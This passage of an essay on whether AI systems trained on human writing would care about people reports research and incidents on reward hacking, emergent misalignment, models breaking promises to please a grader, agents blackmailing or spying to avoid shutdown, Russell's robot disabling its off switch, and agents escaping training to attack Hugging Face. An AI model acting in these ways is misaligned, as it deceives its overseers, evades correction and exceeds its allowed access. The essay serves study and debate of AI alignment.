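Bostrom says little about whether the norms would protect humans. His main concern is that humans should behave well towards the host, and he warns that insisting on our own norms at all costs may be arrogant. He also describes a case in which the host would prefer us to fail. If most of its members were AIs that had escaped their makers' intentions, and they all shared the same goal, they might welcome another such AI.

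*What can we say about the cosmic host* examines the assumptions behind the idea and distinguishes a norm, which lasts because many parties expect one another to follow it, from a rule that a stronger party can impose with almost no effort. Civilisations separated by millions of years of travel could hardly negotiate, so they might have to rely on reasoning in the same way, which very different minds may not do. Some civilisations might be hiding or indifferent to everyone else.

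The same author proposes a short list of norms that cooperative civilisations might share. Two of them, giving weight to every being that matters morally and avoiding irreversible destruction, would probably protect humanity. But the author bases the list partly on the assumption that other civilisations would continue a trend "visible in human philosophy" towards greater impartiality. This assumption uses the moral history of one species to predict the norms of all the others, so Yudkowsky's charge has some force against it.

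### Selling human minds to aliens

Soares thinks a simpler bargain is more plausible. An AI could scan people's brains before killing them, and keep the scans in case it later met aliens who wanted to buy them. The buyers might then run the minds in a small part of their territory. This would be ordinary trade between parties who meet, so it wouldn't require an unusual decision theory or a belief in simulations.

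The AI would have reason to make the scans if what a buyer might give for them, multiplied by the chance of a sale, was worth more than the resources needed for scanning and storage. Those resources could be very small compared with what the AI would lose by slowing down its industry or leaving Earth its sunlight, so even a remote chance of a sale might be enough. But the prospect of a sale would give the AI no reason to keep anybody alive in the meantime, and the wait could be long. Matolcsi thinks that any expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away. If they and the AI approached each other at nearly the speed of light, they would meet after about 50 million years.

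The buyers might not be kind either, since aliens might want human minds for experiments or entertainment. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares accepts that humanity might get a small future in an alien zoo or on an asteroid converted into a computer, and says he is not arguing against this with high confidence. He still counts this as the AI killing us. One reader objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls the rest of the universe, so Soares should not say that everyone will almost certainly die unless he believes it.

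### Would anyone choose to pay?

These bargains work only if someone who has already won a large part of the universe gives up some of it for people they never knew. In Matolcsi's version, those giving it up are human or much like us, so human preferences are relevant evidence. Bostrom observes that people would much prefer a guaranteed galaxy to a 1% chance of a hundred. Anyone who feels that way should be glad to agree now to give up a few planets if humanity succeeds, in exchange for keeping Earth if it fails.

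However, humans would have to keep their side of the bargain when they already knew they were safe. In 2007, Vassar doubted that people could bind themselves to do so. Someone who wanted as many happy lives as possible would also consider it a bad trade, because it uses ten planets to save one. Soares suspects that a successful humanity would find better uses for its resources. Matolcsi replies that a small minority could provide what is needed, and promises to contribute if he lives to see that future.

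He published the promise partly so that an AI might read it and take it as evidence that civilisations like ours make such offers. Alexey Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* tells the machine directly that it is probably in a simulation that tests its benevolence. One objection in a discussion of a related proposal, *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* (2025), is that such promises are poor evidence of what happens elsewhere in the universe, especially if people make them to fool a superintelligence.

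We have much less evidence about what aliens would trade for. They could use the same resources for countless other things, and Soares asks why they would choose us over giant gold obelisks. Most people would find that choice easy, but the aliens would make it according to their own preferences.

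## Do training on human writing and attempts to build in care change the answer?

Yudkowsky's 2008 criticism was about minds with no connection to ours. The most capable AI systems of 2026 are connected to us because companies build them from language models, programs that learn to predict the next piece of a text. Most of that text is human writing, which contains a lot about what people want and why. Developers then train the model to be a helpful assistant, using examples of good answers and people's ratings of its replies. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, such as fixing a faulty program, and a grader, often another program, scores the attempt. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

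### What human ancestry might license

Robyn Dawes argued that a person's own reactions are fair evidence about a group they belong to. A language model is not human, but because it is trained on human writing, it is not a random draw from all possible minds. To predict the next line of a quarrel, it has to represent what each person wants and how they are likely to pursue it. If it later uses the same representations to choose its own actions, it may also acquire some human motives. In the 2023 debate on slight kindness, Christiano added that developers reward AI systems for treating people well.

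John David Pressman's *Varieties of Doom* (2025) separates several outcomes that people lump together as "doom". Pressman thinks that AI systems descended from language models would probably inherit a good deal from humans, perhaps including a liking for company and fun. If so, a future that belonged to them would be much less bleak than a universe of paperclips, though humans could still die out in it.

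Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that language models had already made one of the older worries about AI outdated. The computer scientist Stuart Russell used to illustrate this worry with a household robot that finds the fridge empty and cooks the family cat for dinner. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, could easily have predicted that the family would rather go hungry. Barnett concluded that developers could use a model's judgement as a working description of what people want. Many people had expected such a description to be very hard to write.

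Yudkowsky and his colleagues replied that they had never doubted that a superintelligence would understand human values. One of them, Rob Bensinger, had made the point in the title of a 2013 essay, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. Barnett answered that he was talking about whether people could specify their values, not whether a machine could understand them. He is right that a usable description of human values is progress, but developers still have to make the AI care about those values.

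### Knowing, acting and wanting

An AI's knowledge of human values is little evidence that it cares about them, since a con artist may understand what a lonely person wants better than that person's friends do.

Good behaviour in training is better evidence than knowledge, but it has a similar weakness. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a program that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The program learned to run to the right, and its designers could not distinguish this from seeking the coin as long as running to the right led to the coin.

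Now suppose that one possible version of a model cares about its users, and another cares only about its score. If the grader always rewards what a caring assistant would do, both versions behave identically. By Bayes's rule, evidence that is equally likely under two hypotheses does not change the odds between them:

P(care | good behaviour) / P(score | good behaviour) = P(care) / P(score)

The odds after training therefore depend on which goal was more likely to form in the first place. Human writing might favour care, because it gives the model a ready-made idea of caring about people. But it also describes many students who want to pass their exams, so it gives the model an equally ready-made idea of pleasing an examiner.

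### Do language models have consistent preferences?

If a model's answers about its preferences were random, it would have no values to worry about. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 500 descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed a model two events at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions with the options swapped, then looked for a single ranking that explained the answers.

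In one test, they looked for circles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three options. The largest models produced one less than 1% of the time. Larger models also followed their rankings more closely when asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire. The largest named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

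Some of what the models preferred was disturbing. GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American ones, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. To calculate these exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each kind of good:

U(N) = a ln N + b

where U is how highly the model ranks an outcome with N units of the good, b measures how much it likes the good, and a measures how much it responds to numbers. If a is the same for two goods, the exchange rate between them is e raised to the power of the difference in b divided by a. A model that hardly responds to numbers has a small a, so even slight favouritism produces an enormous exchange rate. The figure of ten to one is therefore better evidence that GPT-4o had a bias than of how strong the bias was.

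The results give some support to the idea that models inherit human tendencies from human writing. Models from different companies ranked the outcomes more alike as they became more capable, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because they learned from much the same text. GPT-4o also discounted future money as people tend to, steeply for the first delay and more gently for later ones. Probably nobody set out to teach it this. The larger models mostly ranked outcomes lower if they gave an AI power through physical force, but they were also more opposed than smaller models to having their own values changed.

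However, these are mostly stated preferences. A model playing a consistent character could give equally consistent answers, and a forced choice produces a ranking even from something that doesn't care either way. The experiment shows that there is something orderly to study, but a final goal would also have to guide what a model does in a long task with real opportunities to act on that goal.

### How far one lesson spreads

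Training a model on one habit can change others, which suggests that its values are not a set of unrelated habits. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure computer code without warning the user. On a selected set of open questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

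Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how a model retrained to write insecure code suggested that a bored user try some expired medicines and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. If the user in the training examples said the code was for a cybersecurity class, the model could write it without turning bad in general. In a later experiment, researchers trained a model to use 19th-century names for birds, and it began to say that a woman's place was in the home.

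People connect careless programming with admiration for Hitler, though no law of nature does, because they think of both as things a bad person might do. The model seems to have learned this connection from human writing. This is good evidence that language models have something close to a human idea of badness, and presumably of goodness too. Some people who worry about AI, including Yudkowsky, speculated that this was very good news, because developers could never teach a model every good thing individually, but a few good examples might make it good in general.

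The same experiment shows how easily the result can go the other way. Training on a few thousand lines of bad code made a polite assistant hostile, so its politeness had not been a settled goal it would protect. Human decency can be fragile too, but learning to write bad code would not normally destroy it.

Bad behaviour learned in training does not always spread this far. In August 2026 researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained a version of their model Claude on the worst tasks they could find, many of which it could pass only by cheating. The resulting model, which they called Hacker Opus, cheated readily on tests. But it was no worse than the ordinary model when an apparently normal user asked for help with a terrorist plot, or when someone urged it to escape onto the internet. It refused both unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

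Other results are mixed. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarises an earlier Anthropic study in which learning to cheat on coding tasks did lead to sabotage and to cooperation with malicious users. When a team at the AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with openly available models, the models reliably learned to cheat but showed the wider misbehaviour only inconsistently. Nobody can yet predict how broadly a model will generalise a given lesson, which is a problem for both optimists and pessimists.

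### Siding with the grader

Højmark and colleagues found a way to tell a model that cares about people from one that cares about its score. They gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs about what their grader rewarded. One copy trained on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, which implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. They then gave both copies a task that could be completed only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor.

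They did this with two versions of OpenAI's model o3, saved at different stages of reinforcement learning. Neither had gone through safety training.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing the task | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version was much more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted, and it often stated the choice explicitly in its written reasoning. The copy that expected a reward for honesty kept its promise 91% of the time, so someone who had tested only that copy might have concluded that the model was honest. This result comes close to directly demonstrating that a model can act on a human value in training without having it as a final goal.

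The researchers checked their method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified which of these each model had been trained to please. They also tested gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model. A version trained to cheat shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed wishes by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

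The method doesn't show why a model sides with its grader. It might seek approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. The result also doesn't hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) reports trying the same experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and finding no such effect. Højmark and colleagues left out safety training, so their figures measure the effect of reinforcement learning by itself, not the behaviour of the o3 that people used.

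The newest models seem to cheat less. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the safety company Gray Swan tested how often AI agents cheated in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, while several other companies' models had rates of 10% or more. But a test of cheating is also a kind of grader, so a low rate could come from a model that cares about honesty or from one that has become better at recognising tests.

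### Which traits spread during training

Christiano argued that an AI would lose its kindness in training only if kindness was a disadvantage there. Researchers can now put this more exactly, using mathematics that the geneticist George Price developed for natural selection. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the same equation describes how a model's behaviour changes in reinforcement learning. For a trait that is visible in the model's answers, the equation is

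ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and T is the average of s over all the answers the model might give. A training step multiplies each answer's probability by a factor, ω. The change in T is the covariance of ω and s, which is positive when training makes answers that show the trait more likely.

Suppose 40% of a model's answers are kind, and a training step makes these 1.2 times as likely. Kind answers then make up 48% of the total. The covariance is 0.48 − 0.40 = 0.08, which equals the increase. The equation is the same whether the grader rewarded kindness or something else that kind answers happened to have, such as a more careful reading of the question.

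Soubki and colleagues demonstrated this with a very small model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a hint, supposedly from another person, and the grader rewarded only correct answers. When at least half the hints in training were correct, the model followed almost every hint in a later test where all the hints were wrong. The grader never rewarded trust in people directly, but training reinforced it because it went together with correct answers.

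A trait has to exist before it can spread. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how fast a behaviour grows with each batch of training:

growth = k × π × A

where π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, A is how much better than average those attempts score, and k is a constant that depends on the training method. If no attempt shows the behaviour, π is zero and training cannot increase it. This may be the most important thing that human writing contributes. Kindness is common in it, so a language model starts reinforcement learning with plenty of kindness for training to amplify or suppress. An AI that had learned only from counting paperclips would have none.

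The same writing also gives the model the idea of working out what a grader wants. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that this strategy becomes more likely to win as training becomes more varied. The strategy helps with every kind of task, so it gets practice on all of them, while a specialised habit gets practice only on the one kind it helps with. If training covers 100 kinds of task in equal numbers, the Beam formula implies that the general strategy could start out 100 times rarer than each specialised habit and still grow as fast.

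In December 2026 Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published Trait Selection Decomposition, a broader framework for measuring these pressures. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) says the group has tested the framework on several training set-ups. It likewise predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

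But caring about what the user wants also works on every task, so variety should help that strategy too. It scores differently from aiming at the score only when the grader makes a mistake, such as passing a program that doesn't do its job. Then aiming at the score does better, and training shifts the model slightly towards it. The accuracy of the graders may therefore matter as much as the variety of the tasks.

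These equations track how often a model behaves in a certain way. They can predict whether kind answers will become more common, but two models may give the same answers while having very different final goals.

### Sutskever's shared circuits

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever* that companies should aim to build an AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life specifically". He also predicted that such an AI will be easier to build than one that cares only about humans, because the AI will be sentient itself.

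He based the prediction on human empathy for animals, which he admitted some people might think too weak. He suggested that empathy appears because the most efficient way for people to model others is with the same circuits they use to model themselves. An efficient AI might do the same, and might then care about other sentient beings without anyone building that care in.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a very similar account of how human empathy began, but they regard it as an accident that an AI would not repeat, because an AI does not start with a humanlike brain. Language models complicate their argument. A model learns to predict people long before it has a role of its own, so when it later represents itself, it may well use what it has learned about people. The same circuits could then represent both the model and people after all, but the model would be using its understanding of humans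 to understand itself, not the other way around.

Shared circuits still would not guarantee care. A torturer uses his own experience of pain to work out what will hurt. Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain might produce social instincts, thinks human compassion depends on particular innate drives as well as the ability to model other people. People with psychopathic traits can be good at reading others yet feel little concern for them. If Byrnes is right, an AI could model human suffering very accurately, using the same circuits it uses to model itself, and still be indifferent to it.

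Sutskever seemed to recognise part of this difficulty. Later in the interview he said he did not know how evolution made people care about their social standing, which takes a great deal of processing to work out. He had considered whether evolution wired desires to fixed places in the brain, and rejected the idea because children who lose half their brain still develop the usual regions in the other half. He was talking about status rather than sympathy, but both require a brain to care about something it has to work out for itself. If nobody knows how evolution did that, it is too early to expect it to happen in a machine by default.

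Patel also objected that even if the plan worked, nearly all sentient beings would eventually be AIs, perhaps trillions of them, so an AI that cared about sentient life in general might give humans very little weight. Sutskever agreed that his criterion might not be the best one, and said only that it belonged on a short list of ideas for companies to consider. He also thought limiting the power of the strongest AI systems would help, but was not sure how to do it.

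Sutskever's prediction has the form that Yudkowsky warned about, since he expects a machine to share a pleasant feature of human minds. But he also proposes a mechanism that researchers could look for. They could check whether a model uses the same internal features to represent its own situation and people's situations, and whether altering those features changes how it treats people.

### Hinton's maternal machine

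Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, does not expect AI to become caring by itself. In an August 2025 talk in Las Vegas, reported in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models with 'maternal instincts'* (Rogelberg, 2025), he predicted that any intelligent AI agent would quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control. He therefore wanted companies to give their models maternal instincts. He said the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

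Hinton's proposal avoids the error Yudkowsky describes, because Hinton starts from what he thinks an AI would want and concludes that somebody has to change it. He also makes a hopeful prediction that most superintelligent mothers would not want to get rid of their maternal instinct, because they would not want us to die. The same reasoning leads people to expect a paperclip maximiser to protect its own goal. The reasoning is sound, but it applies equally to an AI with a slightly wrong version of the instinct, which would also want to keep it.

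The comparison with mothers has limits. Babies control their mothers in only a few ways, such as by crying to be fed, and even a devoted mother decides nearly everything else for them. Children also grow up and take over their own lives, whereas humans would always be less intelligent than the AI. And mothers usually put their own children ahead of other people's, so an AI that felt this way about its owner could be dangerous to everybody else.

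The Canadian philosopher Paul Thagard's theory of emotion suggests a more basic objection. He holds that an emotion combines a judgement about one's situation with changes in the body, such as a racing heart or a rise in hormones. If he is right, a machine without a living body could not feel what a mother feels, however well it described the feeling. But Hinton's plan may not need the feeling, because an AI that reliably protected people as a final goal would keep them alive even if it felt nothing. Thagard's view matters more if the feeling is what keeps a mother caring for her child when she is exhausted and nobody is watching. The designers would then need another way to make an AI's care that reliable.

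Byrnes takes seriously the idea of building in social instincts, and has worked on understanding the human ones well enough to copy them. He is pessimistic about what will happen if nobody does. In Shapira's interview *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*, from March 2026, he expects a later generation of AI to be far less friendly than today's models and to behave like a ruthless sociopath. He thinks present models behave well mostly because they imitate people. An AI that learned mainly by finding out for itself what gets results would lack this source of kindness, and would need a substitute for the drives that make most humans care about one another.

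His forecast, if correct, would weaken the case from human ancestry without contradicting the evidence for it. How much it weakens the case depends on how developers train future systems. If they keep adding reinforcement learning on top of a model of human writing, evidence about today's models will stay relevant for longer.

### Can training build care in?

Neither Hinton nor Sutskever has explained how to produce the care he wants, but two experiments have tried more modest versions of it. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer* describes an attempt to reverse Betley's experiment by training for good behaviour instead of bad. OpenAI's researchers added a small amount of reinforcement learning on realistic conversations that tested traits such as truthfulness, fairness and concern for people's wellbeing. The model improved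 on 44 of 53 tests, including tests of deception and cheating. Training only on conversations about health also improved its behaviour in other areas. Hostile prompts and harmful retraining had less effect on the model than on one without the extra training.

This last result is encouraging because Betley and colleagues had turned a polite model hostile so easily that there was reason to doubt its good behaviour went very deep. But the tests measured behaviour, and a model that had learned to give graders the impression of good character might also improve on most of them.

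The other experiment taught a model the reasons for its values before giving it examples of good behaviour. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why those values matter* reports that Chloe Li and colleagues started with two identical models and a set of cheese preferences. They trained one model on documents that explained the preferences as pro-American, and the other on documents that explained them as a taste for affordable things. They then trained both on the same statements about cheese. The first model became more pro-American on policy questions, while the second came to favour accessible products in art and fashion.

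Li and colleagues then tested the method in more serious scenarios, where an AI agent learned that it was about to be shut down and could try to prevent this by blackmail or spying. Training on documents that explained the intended values reduced one model's rate of harmful behaviour from 54% to 7% and another's from 68% to 5%. Training on rules alone worked less well, because models reinterpreted the rules. In one reinterpretation, deleting the AI was itself the sort of irreversible action that the rules forbade.

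The cheese experiment bears on the difference between acting and wanting. Both models were trained on the same examples of behaviour, so their earlier training text must have determined how each extended those examples to new cases. Developers may therefore be able to shift the starting odds between care and score-seeking, even when good behaviour in training cannot. However, the researchers have not tested whether the effect survives heavy reinforcement learning, during which Højmark and colleagues saw models focus more on the grader.

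### How human-like does a safe AI have to be?

Even successful training would probably give an AI values slightly different from ours. Yudkowsky thinks a small difference could be disastrous. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he imagines a superintelligence that shares every human value except our dislike of boredom. It might find the single best experience and fill the universe with repetitions of it, and nearly everything we wanted from the future would be lost.

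The harm done by a near miss depends on how values combine. If a good future needs ten equally important ingredients and an AI cares about only nine, it will put no resources into the tenth, because they would have to come from something it wanted. People would lose about a tenth of the future's value if the ingredients add together, but all of it if they multiply, since one missing ingredient would then make the total zero. Variety seems to be closer to an ingredient that multiplies, because other pleasures are worth much less without it. Losing mountains would only subtract from the total.

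In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), written partly in reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, Carlsmith accepts that AI systems may have quite alien motives but denies that this alone makes them deadly. The argument from fragility is about a mind that has unlimited power and shapes the whole future to suit itself. A safe AI has a much easier test to pass, which is to do its work acceptably and refuse to seize power in the situations it actually meets. It could pass for reasons no human would share, as long as those reasons still applied when an opportunity to take over arose.

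On Carlsmith's view, people can therefore use machines whose values they would never want to govern the universe. Similarly, most employers would not make their accountant dictator of the world, but they rely on the accountant being unable to become one. A superintelligence might not face the same obstacle, so limiting the power of the strongest systems, as Sutskever wants, would help. Like Yudkowsky, Sutskever warned that we might not like the results if a sufficiently powerful AI single-mindedly pursued even something as sensible as care for sentient life.

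The disagreement is largely about how an AI's motives would extend to situations that were not in its training. The first real chance to seize power is likely to be such a situation, because developers can't safely stage it and an AI might recognise an imitation. Højmark's later version of o3 kept its promises when it thought the grader valued honesty, but an AI about to escape all grading would no longer have that reason to keep them. Language models' success in applying ordinary lessons to unfamiliar questions is evidence for Carlsmith's side, but most of those questions did not give the model a chance to get rid of its grader.

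Human-like motives would make an AI's behaviour in such a situation easier to predict, because people have long experience of what humans do with power. Much of that experience is discouraging. Many rulers who loved their children and kept their word to their friends have killed large numbers of strangers, so an AI with thoroughly human motives could still fail Carlsmith's test.

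## Do pessimists make the same mistake, and when is the human case good evidence?

Pessimists might also mistake an AI for a human being. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) wrote that stories of AI catastrophe "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He argues that intelligence is skill at finding new ways to reach a goal, and that the goal has to come from somewhere else. In his view, despots want power because natural selection shaped human hormones and brain circuits, and nothing similar has shaped a computer program.

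Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, made the same case with the neuroscientist Tony Zador in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. Intelligence helped our ancestors dominate their groups, so we expect intelligence and dominance to go together. LeCun and Zador suggest that we might think differently if we had evolved from elephants, whose females live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. Male elephants do fight for dominance, which suggests that the drive to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. LeCun's view had not softened by October 2026, when Forlini reported it in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

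Pinker is making Yudkowsky's criticism of Yudkowsky's own side, and it is fair when applied to anyone who imagines an AI that resents its makers or enjoys ruling them. But Pinker's premise is very close to the orthogonality thesis. If intelligence comes with no particular goal, it comes with neither a wish to dominate nor any restraint. Pinker finds it telling that few people expect AI to develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to kill or dominate. That suggestion also models AI on a type of human.

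### Does the danger depend on a wish to dominate?

Stuart Russell answered LeCun and Zador in a 2019 online argument, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. There is a probability ε that a person will switch the robot off on the way, but the robot has a button that would disable that person first. The robot delivers the coffee with probability 1 − ε if it ignores the button and with probability 1 if it presses the button. Pressing is therefore better, however small ε is, even though nobody has given the robot hatred, ambition or an instinct to survive.

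Russell's opponents attacked the set-up. Most of what they said amounts to adding two terms. Suppose that pressing the button carries a risk *k* of failing anyway, and that the designers subtract a penalty *L* for harming people, on a scale where the coffee is worth 1. The robot then presses the button only if

ε > *k* + *L*

Zador thought *k* would be large, because people would retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. He added that people think of the murderous plan first because killing is one of the solutions humans default to. This is another charge of anthropomorphism, but about the AI's methods instead of its motives. LeCun concentrated on *L*, and said that leaving out such a safeguard would be like building a car without brakes. A penalty of 1 would be enough here, because ε can't be more than 1.

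A penalty covers only the harms that designers have thought of. Zador unintentionally illustrated the problem when he suggested that an all-powerful robot could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone. That robot would avoid the penalty, but nobody could ever turn it off, an outcome Russell said he wanted to prevent. LeCun mentioned that Facebook, where he worked, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof that a company had given a very powerful system the wrong objective. The example also supports LeCun, since Facebook noticed the problem and changed the objective, and the system did nothing to resist the change.

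Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, summed up the argument as being about whether people can handle AI systems whose goals differ from their own. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success and Russell might not. By that point the argument had little to do with alpha males. Russell may be wrong about safeguards, but he does not attribute a human drive to the machine.

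Pinker also relied on safeguards. In 2015 he thought it bizarre to suppose that engineers would leave them out, and he expected slow progress to allow plenty of time for corrections. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险*, a Chinese report on his September 2026 open letter, he now admits that he underestimated language models and did not expect AI companies to release products so recklessly. He still thinks people exaggerate the risk of extinction.

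### What about systems that are not single-minded?

Russell's robot compares every available plan by its effect on one goal, but a real AI may work differently. Training may give a programming agent a large stock of habits that produce good code, without making it search for whatever would maximise the chance of finished code. Such an agent could understand that controlling the world's computers would help it finish, and still just start writing the program. Many capable people would also find more power useful but never try to seize it. Resources are useful to any agent, but their usefulness affects what an agent does only if it chooses its actions by their results.

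An incident made public in July 2026 shows that an agent can take what it has no right to without being a pure maximiser. *The Gordian Knot of AI Alignment*, published by Common Dreams, recounts how OpenAI agents working on a difficult cybersecurity problem broke out of their training environment and attacked the technology company Hugging Face, hoping to find ways to solve the problem. Their training had encouraged persistence, collaboration and resourcefulness. They wanted access because it would help with a task, much as Russell would have predicted, but they wanted it for one problem and were not trying to control everything. LeCun had pointed out that a coffee robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee.

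The reply to Pinker and LeCun therefore holds fully for a maximiser whose goal has no limit, and partly for agents that pursue a task stubbornly. It is weakest for a system that acts mostly from habit. A pessimist can answer that companies will want agents that plan further ahead, because those will be worth more, and that someone will build one even if others hold back. This is a prediction about people, so human behaviour is the right evidence for it.

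Pessimists might also overestimate what intelligence can achieve. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, an essay on Patel's website, points out that physicists do not run the world. A president is powerful because millions of people accept the authority of the office, and the essay suggests that games such as Go have given us the wrong idea of how anyone gains power. One reader replied that an AI can copy itself and share its memories, so we should compare it to a society rather than a single clever person. The essay predicts that automated companies will outcompete everyone else by ordinary commercial means, so people could still lose their income and influence.

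### The paperclip maximiser as a strict utilitarian

Carlsmith observes that Bostrom's paperclip maximiser closely resembles a familiar kind of person, the total utilitarian, who holds that the best world is the one with the most happiness. A total utilitarian with unlimited power would have a reason to replace everyone with whatever produced the most happiness from the same matter, as the maximiser would have a reason to replace everyone with paperclips.

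Pessimists may have based their standard example of an inhuman mind on utilitarianism, a human moral theory. Carlsmith notes that the worry about AI is supposed to apply to many kinds of goal, including curing cancer or some odd mix left over from training. Yet the AI in these discussions often fills the universe with copies of one thing, which people unfamiliar with utilitarianism might not have imagined.

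The resemblance does not help optimists much, though, because it means a mind could get its goal from human ethics and still kill everyone. Carlsmith thinks a separate trait, niceness, protects people from one another. Niceness involves giving some weight to what others want. He imagines a sect of law-abiding people who spend all their spare money on paperclips, which they keep in their garages. Their neighbours would have nothing to fear, even though the sect likes the same objects as the paperclip maximiser.

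Yudkowsky recognises this trait. In an interview, he asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by very slow aliens whose society he disliked. Yudkowsky accepted that Fridman was nice and would not simply slaughter them all to escape. He still does not expect niceness to appear in AI by default, and Carlsmith says he may be right. It would therefore matter whether an AI respected anyone in its way, as well as what it wanted to make.

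### Does it matter where an argument comes from?

Critics of AI pessimism often explain the fear instead of answering it. The entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan told Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, that extinction by AI is "a made-up risk" that exists mainly because of science fiction. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the AI industry has taken advantage of a long history of stories about intelligent machines. Both may be right about why so many people find the idea believable, but something can appear in fiction first and still happen, as journeys to the Moon did.

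The same objection applies to Yudkowsky when he dismisses an argument because it began with optimism. Rejecting a claim because of its source is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy, though the source does matter when we have to take somebody's word for the claim.

A charge of anthropomorphism is more useful when it identifies a particular premise. If someone argues that an AI would keep us because it would be lonely without us, a critic can ask why it would feel lonely. If the only answer is that people do, that premise is unsupported, whatever led someone to make the argument.

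In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Amanda Gefter thinks that stories about AI developing a will to survive reveal more about people than about language models. She also checks a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari had told television audiences, in which GPT-4 hired a human to solve a visual puzzle for it and lied about being a robot. Gefter compared his version with the transcripts of the experiment and calls it "wildly misleading". Her comparison is a better reason to doubt the story than any explanation of why people enjoy telling it.

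### What would count against the critique?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that no evidence from today's AI systems could ever refute Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. The three founded the AI company Mechanize, so they have a stake in the matter, but their argument still needs an answer.

Yudkowsky and Soares call friendly behaviour weak evidence, because many different goals could produce it. Barnett and colleagues object that we could say this about anyone. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everybody, but we assume generosity unless we have specific evidence of a plot. The comparison is a good one, but it relies on our long experience of colleagues, very few of whom are poisoners, and we have no such experience of superintelligences.

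Barnett and colleagues are more persuasive about AIs' bad behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares cite blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and Grok's antisemitism, among other cases, as evidence of alien motives. These are all human faults, so they fit a theory of humanlike motives at least as well. An AI with human faults and superhuman power could still be dangerous, but the danger wouldn't come from alien motives.

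A claim about superintelligence can be true even if nobody can test it yet. If an optimist and a pessimist expect the same behaviour from every weaker system, early results can't show which of them is right. But anyone who is nearly certain of a claim that nobody can check needs very strong arguments for it. This applies to LeCun's "zero concerns" as much as to Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom.

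The critique of anthropomorphic optimism is easier to test than the forecast of extinction, because part of it is about forecasters. Researchers could ask people to predict the results of new selection experiments like Wade's, or what an AI agent will do in an unfamiliar game, and ask them separately which result they would prefer. The critique predicts that wrong forecasts will tend to err towards the result the forecaster preferred. If they were just as likely to err the other way, that would be strong evidence against this part of the critique. The researchers should let people suggest their own outcomes, since Yudkowsky's explanation is that some possibilities never come to mind.

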